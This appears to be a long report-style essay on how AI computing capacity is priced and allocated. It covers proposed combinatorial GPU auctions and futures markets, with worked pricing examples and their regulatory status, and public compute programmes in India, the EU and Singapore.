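Buyers of computing capacity often can't see its market price. An AI company that needs a thousand GPUs for a month usually calls a few cloud providers, describes the configuration it wants and waits for quotes. Another customer may be paying far less for the same chips. In 2025 Auctionomics, whose founders had worked on FCC auctions, proposed selling GPU time through similar auctions instead. The government normally controls who uses spectrum, but under this plan companies would still own the chips and the government would have no say in who used them.

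### The partnership and the Bloomberg essay

Paul Milgrom, a Stanford economist who shared the 2020 Nobel prize for work on auction theory, helped design the FCC's first auctions in 1994. In 2008 he and Silvia Console Battilana founded Auctionomics, which designs markets for governments and companies. In July 2025, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced that they would build a financial market for computing capacity. OneChronos runs an electronic market for American shares that was handling up to $6.5 billion of trades a day that year.

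Auctionomics and OneChronos plan a market for forwards, contracts in which a buyer and a seller agree now on the price of something the seller will deliver later. A university could fix in January what it will pay for GPU time in June. Computers would match buyers and sellers through combinatorial auctions, which accept bids on packages. The partners say a bidder could eventually ask for a bundle of computing time, electricity and energy storage.

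The partners point to the FCC's incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, for which Auctionomics supplied mathematical models. Television stations offered to give up channels for payment, and mobile carriers bid for the frequencies this would free. The auction is the closest spectrum precedent for a GPU market because private parties were selling as well as buying. The partners also say it enabled television streaming, although Netflix had been streaming since 2007.

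Salmon (2025) took up the idea in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, published in Bloomberg in September 2025, and added oil to the comparison. Salmon expects a public market to let buyers compare offers without calling every provider. Companies could resell spare capacity, which would make buying less risky and increase the number of sellers. Buyers and sellers could also hedge by making trades that gain money when their main business loses it. Investors would then bear less risk and pay for more data centres.

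Salmon also sees a benefit for power grids. Data centre operators commonly promise to be running 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. An operator that promised 98% or 99% could cut its power use when the grid was strained, and a utility might then approve a larger site. In a good year the operator would have hours left over, which it could sell at short notice in a liquid market, one with many active buyers and sellers.

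### Why bid on packages

A developer training a model may need several blocks of GPU time in a row, and getting only half of them may be almost useless. Suppose a data centre is selling two blocks, Monday and Tuesday. The developer values the two days together at $100,000 but either day alone at only $10,000. A hospital wants Monday and values it at $40,000, and a film studio wants Tuesday and values it at $45,000.

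If the data centre auctions Monday and then Tuesday, with rising bids, the trainer has to pay about 40 for Monday before finding out what Tuesday will cost. With these rivals, it gets Tuesday for about 45, so it spends 85 in all and gains 15.

But the trainer doesn't know what the studio will bid. If the studio valued Tuesday at 95, the trainer would drop out at 90, the most Tuesday can add once the trainer has Monday. It would lose 30, having paid 40 for a day worth only 10 on its own. If the studio valued Tuesday at 70, the trainer would win it for 70 and spend 110 on a pair worth 100, because losing 10 is better than dropping out and losing 30. Economists call this the exposure problem. A cautious trainer would avoid it by bidding no more than 10 for Monday. The days would then go to the hospital and the studio, which together value them at 85, 15 less than the trainer does.

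The FCC's first auctions reduced this risk by selling many licences at the same time and keeping bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise any bid. A carrier could therefore watch prices in neighbouring areas before committing further, but it could still win only some of the licences it needed.

With package bids, the trainer can offer 100 for Monday and Tuesday together and 10 for either day alone. The offer of 100 applies only if the trainer gets both days. The auctioneer's computer compares the possible allocations:

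| Monday goes to | Tuesday goes to | Total value of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Trainer | 100 |
| Hospital | Studio | 85 |
| Trainer | Studio | 55 |
| Hospital | Trainer | 50 |

More generally, suppose bid j offers an amount b_j for some package. The computer sets x_j to 1 if it accepts the bid and 0 if it rejects it, and looks for the choices that maximize the sum of b_j × x_j. It can't sell the same block twice or accept more than one bid from the same bidder. In the example, it accepts the trainer's bid of 100.

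It then has to set a price. If winners paid what they bid, the trainer would try to guess its rivals' bids and offer only slightly more. The rule named after the economist William Vickrey avoids this by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. The hospital and the studio would have had 85 of value without the trainer and have none with it, so the trainer pays 85 and gains 15. The trainer's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays, so it can do no better than bid its true value. If the studio had valued Tuesday at 70, the rivals' total of 110 would have exceeded the trainer's 100, and the trainer would have lost the auction and paid nothing.

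Vickrey prices can also be lower than the seller would like. Suppose the trainer valued the pair at only 80. The hospital and the studio would then win, with bids totaling 85. Without the hospital, the best allocation would be worth 80. With it, the studio gets a value of 45, so the hospital pays the difference, 35. Similarly, the studio pays 40. The seller collects 75, although the trainer had offered 80. Several regulators that have sold spectrum by package bidding therefore raise the winners' payments until no losing bidder or group of losers has offered more.

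Two blocks make only three possible packages, but 24 hourly blocks make more than 16 million, so bidders need a way to state rules instead of writing a separate bid for each package. In Salmon's examples, a buyer might prefer B200 chips but accept more hours on H100s at a slightly lower total price, or might let the data centre interrupt a job if somebody else needed the chips urgently. Salmon expects AI agents to turn such instructions from plain English into bids. OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, says the company started in 2016 because machine learning had just made combinatorial auctions fast enough for financial markets.

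### Differences from an FCC auction

When the FCC sells new licences, it is the only seller. In a GPU market, Monday's block might belong to one cloud company and Tuesday's to another, and the Vickrey rule can then require the exchange to pay out more than it collects. Under the rule, each seller would receive what its block adds to the value that everyone else gets. This example assumes that running the chips costs their owners nothing extra. Without Monday's block, the best use of Tuesday's would be the studio's, worth 45. The trainer's use of both blocks is worth 100, so Monday's adds 55. Without Tuesday's block, the hospital would use Monday's, for a value of 40, so Tuesday's adds 60. The exchange would owe the sellers 115 and collect 85 from the trainer, and somebody would have to cover the missing 30 every time such a trade took place.

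An exchange could use other prices that balance, but they would give traders some reason to misstate what they want or force the exchange to turn down some worthwhile trades. Auctionomics and OneChronos did not specify a pricing rule when they announced the partnership. They also have not said exactly what they will sell. Buyers tend to think in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, while sellers think in clusters and hours. In an interview for Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, Milgrom declined to describe in detail the unit the partners had invented to connect the two.

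An FCC licence typically lasts ten years or more, so a carrier that loses an auction may wait a long time for another chance. Unsold GPU hours are worthless once they pass, but new ones go on sale every day, so a company that loses can try again the next day and learn from the previous day's prices. Mistakes therefore matter less, which weakens the case for an elaborate auction for short jobs. The case is stronger for a training run that needs thousands of linked chips for two months.

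Winning GPU time also doesn't exclude competitors the way a spectrum licence does. The winner has particular chips to itself for an hour, but a competitor can rent identical chips elsewhere. The money goes to the chips' owners, less whatever the exchange charges, so the public gets no auction revenue. Unlike the supply of spectrum, the supply of chips grows when prices stay high.

Nobody has to use the new market. A cloud company can keep selling GPU time by phone, whereas a carrier that wants newly released frequencies has to go to the FCC's auction. Littlepage likes to quote Milgrom's remark that "the best auction is the one that people use." When the partners announced their plan, they named no companies that had agreed to trade.

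### What had opened by late 2026

In September 2025, according to Salmon, the partners hinted that their market would open very soon. Eleven months later, Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) reported that OneChronos was still waiting for federal approval. Littlepage expected the market to be running by the end of 2026, but nobody had reported a launch by early December.

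A competitor, Compute Exchange, had already held GPU auctions. Network World's *Compute Exchange aims to disrupt AI compute access with auction-based platform* describes how they worked. A buyer posted a binding bid, which could request just the cheapest available A100 (an older Nvidia chip) or also specify the region, memory and level of service. The auction had an open period, then two hours in which nobody could cancel but buyers could raise their bids to get a match. Every provider had accepted the same service agreement, so buyers didn't have to spend weeks comparing terms.

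Compute Exchange had worked with about a dozen providers and held two private auctions before its first public session on 25 February 2025, which consisted of six auctions. By July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) was calling it a "procurement marketplace", and it was starting to match buyers of used chips with suppliers. That sounds more like brokerage, though the company may still hold auctions. In a press release carried by Fortune (2026), Fluence announced auctions for clusters of reserved GPUs. A buyer can start one by publishing its requirements for providers to bid on, or a provider can start one by listing capacity for buyers to bid on.

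Established exchanges chose a simpler product, the futures contract, which is a standardised forward that traders can buy and sell on an exchange. It can settle in cash, so nobody has to deliver any GPU time. CME Group (2026), which owns the exchange where American crude oil futures trade, announced that it would list two such contracts on 5 October, subject to regulatory review, based on the rents of the H100 and the newer B200. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that each contract covers a month's rent for a single GPU and settles against a price index that the New York firm Silicon Data publishes.

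Suppose a cloud company with 1,000 H100s sells 1,000 of these contracts for next month at $2.70 an hour. If the index falls to $2.20, its rental income for a 730-hour month drops by $365,000, and its futures gain $365,000. If the index rises, the company loses as much on the futures as it gains in rent. An AI developer that rents chips would buy futures instead.

CME missed its date. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had asked for public comment on computing contracts, and Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval in time. Comments closed on 20 October, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026). Nine days later, Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) reported that the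 regulator had received more than 100 comments.

Kalshi, a prediction market that the CFTC also regulates, already let customers trade on the weekly and monthly rents of Nvidia chips. Kalshi (2026) derives forward curves from those trades, which show the rents that traders expect in later months. Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, asked why CME's contract needed a long review when Kalshi already offered something similar.

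| Venue | Product | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Exchange | Auctions of rented GPUs; market for used chips | Auctions since early 2025; used-chip market opened July 2026 |
| Fluence | Auctions for reserved clusters | Announced August 2026 |
| Kalshi | Contracts on weekly and monthly GPU rents | Trading by July 2026 |
| CME | H100 and B200 futures | Missed its October 2026 start |
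| Architect and Nodal | Computing futures | Seeking approval in November 2026 |
| OneChronos | Forwards matched by combinatorial auction | Awaiting approval in August 2026 |

The status of Architect and Nodal comes from *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026). The venues' announcements discuss the size of the AI industry at length but give no trading volumes for GPU time. The closest figure is the six auctions at Compute Exchange's first public session. OneChronos's $6.5 billion a day is in shares, and shows only that its software can handle a busy market.

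### Uneven quality

Littlepage, who is trying to build this market, told Axios that computing capacity "fails every measure of being a commodity." One hour of it isn't interchangeable with another, because an H100 in a tightly linked cluster can do work that an H100 with slow connections can't, and reliability and security vary too. Nobody can store computing capacity or transport it either, though the transport problem matters less than the others because customers can rent chips remotely.

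This creates basis risk, the risk that a hedger's own price moves differently from the index. Suppose the cloud company in the futures example has slow connections, and its rent falls from $2.70 to $2.00 while the index falls only to $2.20. The company loses $511,000 in rent and gains $365,000 on its futures, so $146,000 of the loss is uncovered.

The pseudonymous essayist formvfunction, in *Could Compute Become a Commodity?*, replies that traders need only standardise the main features, such as the chip, region and reliability, and can leave the rest to package bids. Crude oil also varies, so traders set prices for a few grades and price the others above or below them. CME plans separate contracts for the H100 and B200. Architect Financial Technologies (2026) plans a network that would let traders exchange futures for actual GPU capacity.

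More grades make a hedge more accurate, but they also divide traders among more contracts. Each grade may also be short-lived. Oil traders have used the same main American grade since 1983, while an H100 contract will lose its purpose as data centres replace their H100s.

Package bids handle uneven quality better than a single price does, because buyers can specify which differences matter to them. But if every buyer asks for something different, the auction may not produce a price that anyone else can use. OneChronos would then be better at matching buyers with sellers than at providing the public reference price that Salmon wants.

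### Thin trading and price indices

A cash-settled futures contract is only as reliable as its index. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the preliminary view that computing may not yet be uniform or liquid enough to support a normal futures market. Some GPU indices rely partly on list prices that cloud companies set themselves. The CFTC asked how to stop a provider from shifting an index by changing its list price, moving capacity to or from a venue the index covers, or timing its trades.

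Traders could be strongly tempted to manipulate the index. For a trader with 20,000 monthly contracts, each ten-cent move in the index is worth about $1.5 million. In a market with few transactions, the trader might be able to move the index by ten cents with a handful of losing deals that cost much less than that.

Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, defended Silicon Data's indices at a CFTC advisory meeting in August. He argued that they draw on many specialist cloud companies, as well as on Compute Exchange, and don't depend on the prices of a few giants (Kutler 2026, *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*). He thought a long comment period would be a mistake. But DRW and CME's venture arm have both invested in Silicon Data, Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, and Carmen Li runs both Silicon Data and Compute Exchange. These ties are a good reason for an independent audit, though they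 don't show that the indices are wrong.

Other firms are trying to collect better data. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures on an index of live spot trades from the company Ornn, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* (2026). Compute Desk, which raised $45 million in November, builds its indices from customers' invoices, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026). Invoices are harder to fake than list prices, but the method depends on enough companies handing them over, which no law requires.

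Supporters also point to electricity, which has had working spot and forward markets since the 1990s even though it is hard to store, so a good does not have to be storable to have futures. But in many regions generators have to sell on the spot market through an auction run by one grid operator, and GPU owners have no such operator. Amazon, Microsoft and Google may see little benefit in publishing prices that would help their customers bargain, although Salmon thinks sellers would welcome the chance to compete for every contract.

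### Long private contracts

Much of the money in computing is spent outside daily markets. Sean (2026) reports in *ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal* that ChronoScale and a partner signed a contract worth up to $7.5 billion to run a 65-megawatt AI campus in Texas for six years. *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* (Compute Forecast, 2026) reports that Boost Run agreed to provide the AI developer Cohere with dedicated GPUs for five years for about $525.6 million. The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that private agreements like these account for most of the market's economic value. Spot prices may therefore reflect only the smaller, remaining part of the market.

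Long contracts don't rule out a spot market. Cohere could resell hours it didn't need if its contract allowed that, and a small market can set prices for a larger one, as often happens with oil. A developer that depends on guaranteed access to thousands of chips will probably still sign a long contract first and use the spot market only for small adjustments. Combinatorial auctions could then be useful for moving spare capacity to people who want it, even if the largest AI companies still get most of their chips through long contracts.

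Another objection, from a reader of Upstarts Media, was that GPU rents tend to fall, so few traders would bet on a rise and hedging would be expensive. But traders can build a steady fall into the futures price and hedge only against surprises, so it isn't really a problem. And H100 rents in fact rose in the winter of 2025–26.

### Would a liquid market bring more investment?

Money has been flowing into data centres even without a way to hedge, although Salmon wrote that it was hard to see how anyone could raise trillions of dollars for them without one. Kutler cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest $1.019 trillion in 2026. That year, CME's futures did not open on time and OneChronos was still waiting for approval.

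Spectrum auctions are also a weaker precedent for trading GPU time than they seem. American carriers built their first mobile phone networks in the 1980s with licences from hearings and lotteries. They invested more after auctions began in 1994, but the FCC was also releasing new frequencies then and giving the winners exclusive use of them for years. Auctions helped by getting licences quickly to companies that wanted to build, whereas lotteries had often given them to speculators. That benefit came from a good first sale and had little to do with frequent trading afterwards. Salmon notes that buyers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on spectrum since 1994, and that nearly all of it has been sold "just once."

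The oil precedent has a similar problem. Salmon says a shortage of capital held back exploration until crude futures arrived in about 1983, but American drilling had already peaked at the end of 1981. It collapsed in 1986 when the oil price fell, even though crude futures were trading by then.

Hedging is more likely to help smaller companies, which can't pay for chips with profits from another business, such as a search engine. Leon Marshall of the start-up Marble, quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *Marble's $11M Bet* (2026), says a lender wants to know who will rent the chips, at what price and for how long. Futures can fix the price but can't guarantee that anyone will rent the chips, so an operator with idle GPUs would lose its income even with a perfect hedge. Littlepage argues that combinatorial auctions could also deal with the risk that a customer won't pay, by letting sellers set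 conditions on whom they trade with. That would be useful because some of the largest buyers are AI companies that lose billions of dollars a year.

If lenders became more confident, smaller operators could borrow more cheaply and order more chips. But while memory remains scarce, much of the extra money would go toward outbidding other buyers for the same chips.

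## Public computing in India and Europe: allocation when the state buys capacity

The Indian government and the European Union pay for computing capacity and decide who may use it. This is computing's closest equivalent to the old comparative hearings for broadcast licences, in which officials chose among applicants and the winners paid nothing. India mostly subsidises time on chips that private companies own, while the EU and its member states buy supercomputers.

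### How India buys GPU time

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about Rs 104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an analysis in which computing accounts for more than 40% of the budget.

The IndiaAI Mission doesn't own the chips in its main pool. It asks companies to quote an hourly price for each type of GPU, and the lowest quote (L1) sets the price for that type. Other qualified companies can typically join the panel of providers by matching it. Companies compete to supply the chips, but nobody bids to use them, whereas a spectrum regulator sells to the highest bidder. After three rounds, the average L1 price was nearly Rs 115 an hour and an H100 cost about Rs 140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*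 (2026).

Ten companies won places in the first round and agreed to supply 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced that the pool had passed 34,000 in May 2025, and IANS (2026) put it at 38,231 in March 2026. These figures are for GPUs that companies have offered, and installation took longer. The first winners had six months from 7 February 2025 to install theirs, a deadline much like the build-out milestones in spectrum licences. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that two of the ten, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had deployed nothing when the mission reviewed their progress in mid-2025, and that both replied that they had until 7 August.

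Students, start-ups, researchers, universities and government departments can apply for GPU time through an online portal, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*. The government pays 40% of the price for most uses, which lowers the average to about Rs 69 an hour, though officials now usually quote Rs 65. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, compared the average bid with a global rate of about Rs 259. The average bid includes cheaper chips, however, and bids for high-end computing were about Rs 150, or 58% of the global rate. After the subsidy, users pay about a third of the global rate for high-end computing.

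In India, developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks, can get free computing. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the full subsidy covers only work on the core model. The government chooses the developers by simple comparative selection. According to PIB, the government's press office, more than 500 teams submitted proposals, and officials chose 12 in the first two phases.

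The winners keep the intellectual property in their models, but the government may ask for equity in return. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is set to receive shares in Sarvam, one of the 12 winners, in connection with the subsidised computing. A 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million at Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion. American broadcasters, by contrast, never gave the public a share of the value of their free licences.

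### How much of the Indian pool is in use

India's government had 15 providers on its panel and had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to the latest official figures, given in a reply to parliament in August 2026 and reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 38,231 GPUs can supply about 335 million GPU-hours a year, so those projects would occupy the whole pool for only about ten days.

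True use may be several times higher, because the total may not include hours for the 20 foundation models that the reply lists separately. One developer running 4,000 GPUs for six months would need 17.5 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. But a sanctioned hour is only permission to use a chip, and the reply doesn't give the number of hours used.

Officials think demand is too low. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," one told Business Standard in October 2026. At the industry's request, the government agreed to let providers sell their computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. Providers have good reason to want this, because the H100 price of Rs 140 is about $1.60, while the index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 in October.

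The government is also changing the next tender, for 10,000 GPUs. It plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners and hand it out as people apply. If it buys every hour, the 438 million GPU-hours would cost about Rs 50 billion at Rs 115 each, nearly half of the mission's budget. Taxpayers would then bear the loss when chips sit idle, which until now has fallen on the providers.

Two weeks after reporting the weak uptake, Business Standard reported in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that Indian AI companies had money but were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be true if the pool has the wrong chips or too few of them linked together, or if companies don't want to go through an application. The government would need to find out which of these applies before buying another 438 million hours.

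Sahdev objects on different grounds, arguing that computing gets cheaper without public help, so India should spend more on data in its own languages. Better algorithms do keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability. But the price of renting an H100 rose by well over a third between October 2025 and October 2026, so a government that had fixed its price early got a bargain, provided somebody uses the chips.

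### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that has bought supercomputers with national governments since 2018. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, it controls 35% to 50% of the time on each of its established machines. The host country's side controls the rest. EuroHPC measures its research awards in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, a single server that usually has four GPUs on these machines.

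EuroHPC has also chosen 19 AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer for AI with data, training and technical support. Applicants for computing time choose among several tracks. The figures below come mostly from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide from IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| Track | Intended users | Size of award | Time to decision | Test |
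|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 2 weeks | Innovation and impact |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, firms in EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 1 month | Peer review |
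| Regular | Large research projects | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 4 months | Peer review |
| Extreme Scale | Exceptionally large research projects | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 6 months | Peer review |

Two more tracks offer small amounts of time for testing and developing code. Applicants must generally be based in the EU or an associated country, and they pay nothing. In return, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, they acknowledge the machines in their publications, help with publicity events and submit a final report. The largest award to a firm, 2.4 million GPU-hours, would cost about $6.6 million at the October 2026 rent for an H100, though many of the machines have older chips that rent for less.

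EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 30% of EuroHPC's computing time for the three industrial tracks and up to 25% for AI for Science. On a machine where EuroHPC controls half the time, those limits equal 15% and 12.5% of the total. At least 45% of EuroHPC's share remains for other uses, such as climate models and simulations of new materials.

Peer reviewers score scientific proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. In EuroHPC's AI for Science track, proposals that pass get computing time in order of arrival, so a good proposal that arrives early can beat a better one that arrives late. Because EuroHPC only has to decide whether each proposal on this track is good enough, it mostly avoids the fine comparisons that slowed the FCC's hearings.

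EuroHPC's call pages don't compare the hours people request with the hours they get, so it is hard to tell how oversubscribed the machines are. The clearest sign of excess demand is a warning in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) that parts of some machines may be unavailable "due to high demand." An applicant who finds one machine full can try another, or apply for the host country's share. For instance, Cineca's *Hardware Utilization* lists two grant programmes besides EuroHPC's that offer researchers free time on Leonardo in Italy.

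### Pooled computing as a commons

The US National AI Research Resource is smaller and depends partly on donations. It began in 2024 as a pilot in which federal agencies offered time on their supercomputers and technology companies donated cloud credits. Like EuroHPC, it awards time based on proposals, mainly to researchers and teachers.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats both programmes as steps toward a commons, a resource that its users manage together. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had shared for generations without exhausting them. She found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear rules about membership, match what people took with what they contributed, and let most users help change the rules.

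EuroHPC has clear membership rules, but its users contribute no money, and a board of governments, the European Commission and three industry associations sets the rules. By Garrido-Merchán's criteria, it is closer to an ordinary state programme. Computing capacity also lacks the problem that made Ostrom's cases difficult, which was keeping outsiders away from a resource such as a fishery.

A group of universities could buy a cluster together and vote on how to share it. Voting might produce better decisions, since scientists know which jobs are urgent, but it wouldn't provide the money for the chips.

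### Which faults of the old hearings have returned

Allocating public computing also causes delays, though milder ones than the FCC's hearings, which took 720 days on average. EuroHPC schedules six months for an Extreme Scale decision but accepts proposals only twice a year, so someone who just misses a deadline can wait about a year. The EuroHPC figures are scheduled times, whereas the FCC measured how long its hearings took. Other people use the machine in the meantime, so it is the applicant who is hurt by the delay. Small firms wait only days, because nobody judges the merit of their projects.

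Delays waste more when a state buys computing capacity than when it allocates spectrum, because chips age, unlike frequencies. A list by EuroHPC JU (2026) showed the new supercomputer for the AI Factory in Poznań, Poland, as still in preparation in January, and EuroHPC's board approved the call for tenders only in November. That month the board also cancelled the tender for INNOVATE, a machine for industry, and approved a new tender for an industrial supercomputer, according to the list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

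Both programmes leave officials considerable discretion. Winners of certain EU innovation awards get industrial time without further evaluation, and EU-funded research projects skip peer review for AI for Science. Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed simulation of the planet, has its own procedure, set out in an earlier EuroHPC JU decision. The Commission and EuroHPC's executive director assess a request, and the board decides. In India, IANS reports that government entities had 78 of the 190 approved projects in March 2026, compared with 27 for universities and researchers. This could reflect favouritism or more applications from government departments, but it is impossible to tell which without figures for rejected applications.

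The evidence of lobbying is about suppliers. Indian providers asked for permission to sell abroad and got it, and the next tender will guarantee them five years of sales. There is no comparable evidence that applicants for computing time have won awards through political pressure. Applicants also have less to gain from such pressure than broadcasters did, because a EuroHPC award lasts a year at most, whereas a station owner could expect to renew a licence and could sell the station with its licence.

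India has a documented problem of unused capacity because providers can't find enough customers for their chips, whereas after the FCC's lotteries speculators held licences that other companies wanted. There is also no evidence that EuroHPC's users leave awarded hours unused on purpose. They would gain nothing by doing so, since the hours expire, though EuroHPC's call pages don't report what share goes unused. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) calls access to EuroHPC's machines open and transparent, but recommends a better website for retrieving data on EuroHPC's projects.

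### What an auction would do

Few public programmes auction their computing hours, because the people they exist to serve would usually lose. Suppose a supercomputing centre auctions 100,000 GPU-hours when similar chips rent for $2.50 an hour elsewhere. A university group that forecasts floods has a $50,000 computing grant, so it can bid at most 50 cents an hour for all the hours. A start-up that would otherwise spend $250,000 on a cloud provider can outbid the group by offering up to $2.50 an hour.

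The start-up wins and pays just over $50,000. It saves almost $200,000, but does only the computing it would have done anyway. No one makes the flood forecasts, even if they would have been worth millions to people living near the river. If several start-ups compete, they bid the price up to about $2.50, and the centre ends up selling computing like any other cloud company.

The government would also learn little more from the auction than from a price list, because the start-up's bid mainly reflects what another cloud provider would charge.

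Letting only researchers bid would keep the start-up out, but researchers would bid with grant money, so the groups with the largest budgets would win. An artificial currency avoids this. In 1968, Ivan Sutherland described how users of a computer at Harvard bid for time in a currency that had no other use. More important projects received more of it. Someone still had to decide which projects were important, but users could choose between a few hours in the afternoon and many more at night.

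A government can also give researchers money or vouchers to rent computing capacity from any company they choose. India's subsidy works partly this way, though users must choose from the panel. Vouchers work well for small jobs but are less reliable for a project that needs thousands of linked chips during a shortage, when cloud companies may have none to rent at any price.

Even a small fee might make people ask for fewer hours. India charges most users and has weak demand, while EuroHPC charges nothing and has to turn people away from some machines. The programmes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much, but it suggests that both could experiment with their prices.

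### Buying more capacity

A government that runs short of computing capacity can buy more, whereas the FCC had to turn one applicant down when two wanted the only free television channel in a city. India's pool grew from 14,000 GPUs in March 2025 to 38,231 a year later. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes plans for 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade, which would raise Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold.

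The EU also wants several "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips and costing €4–5 billion. The Council of the EU changed EuroHPC's rules in January 2026 to allow them. In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe planned seven for about €30 billion. The limits are money, electricity, construction time and the memory shortage that private buyers also face. While that shortage lasts, some of the chips governments buy will be ones that would otherwise have gone to other customers.

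An applicant the government refuses can also get computing capacity elsewhere. India's pool of 38,231 GPUs was about a quarter of 1% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2026, even if each is counted as an H100. A company that fails to get a Large Scale award can rent from a cloud provider the same week, whereas a company that lost a hearing at the FCC had no legal way to broadcast on that channel. But a refusal may end the project of a university group that can't afford to rent, which is a good reason for public programmes to concentrate on users who can't pay.

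## Singapore's data centre awards: allocating power and land instead of chips

Companies in Singapore buy their own chips, but the government controls most of the land where they could install them. Since 2022 it has held two contests to decide who may build new data centres, and it measures the awards in megawatts of electric power. These contests resemble a competition for broadcasting licences even more closely than the Indian and European programmes do, because a company that loses has few other ways to build a large data centre in Singapore, whereas one that EuroHPC turns down can rent chips from somebody else.

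### The pause of 2019–2022

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) told parliament in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) that the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial State land in the previous five years, with a total capacity of 768 MW. In the five years before that, it had approved 12, with a total capacity of 307 MW. The average capacity of an approved data centre had therefore risen from about 26 MW to 55 MW.

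In 2019 the government told the industry that it was pausing the growth of data centres. It stopped releasing State land for them and stopped companies from developing new ones on existing State land. Because the state owns most of the country's land, it could do this without requiring permits to own or run chips. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which works to attract foreign investors, explained in 2022 that data centres use a lot of land, water and energy and add to Singapore's carbon emissions.

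Capacity kept growing anyway. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) put it at about 1,000 MW in 2021. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that it was more than 1,600 MW by October 2026, including 200 MW the government had awarded only that August. Without that award, capacity grew by about 400 MW, and the first contest accounts for only about 80 MW of this growth. Most of the rest probably came from projects that already had approval in 2019, though the two totals may not measure capacity in the same way.

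### Two calls for applications

EDB runs the contests with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) lists the criteria for the first contest, and EDB's *Launch of second Data Centre* (2025) gives those for the second. The agencies announced the winners in two EDB notices, *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023) and *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026).

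| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Winners announced | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW, in four equal parts |
| Winners | AirTrunk and ByteDance (jointly), Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
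| Highest PUE allowed | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Energy sources | Proposals for renewable energy and new fuels | At least 50% from approved green sources |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, a site whose computers draw 50 MW can use at most 12.5 MW more for cooling and everything else.

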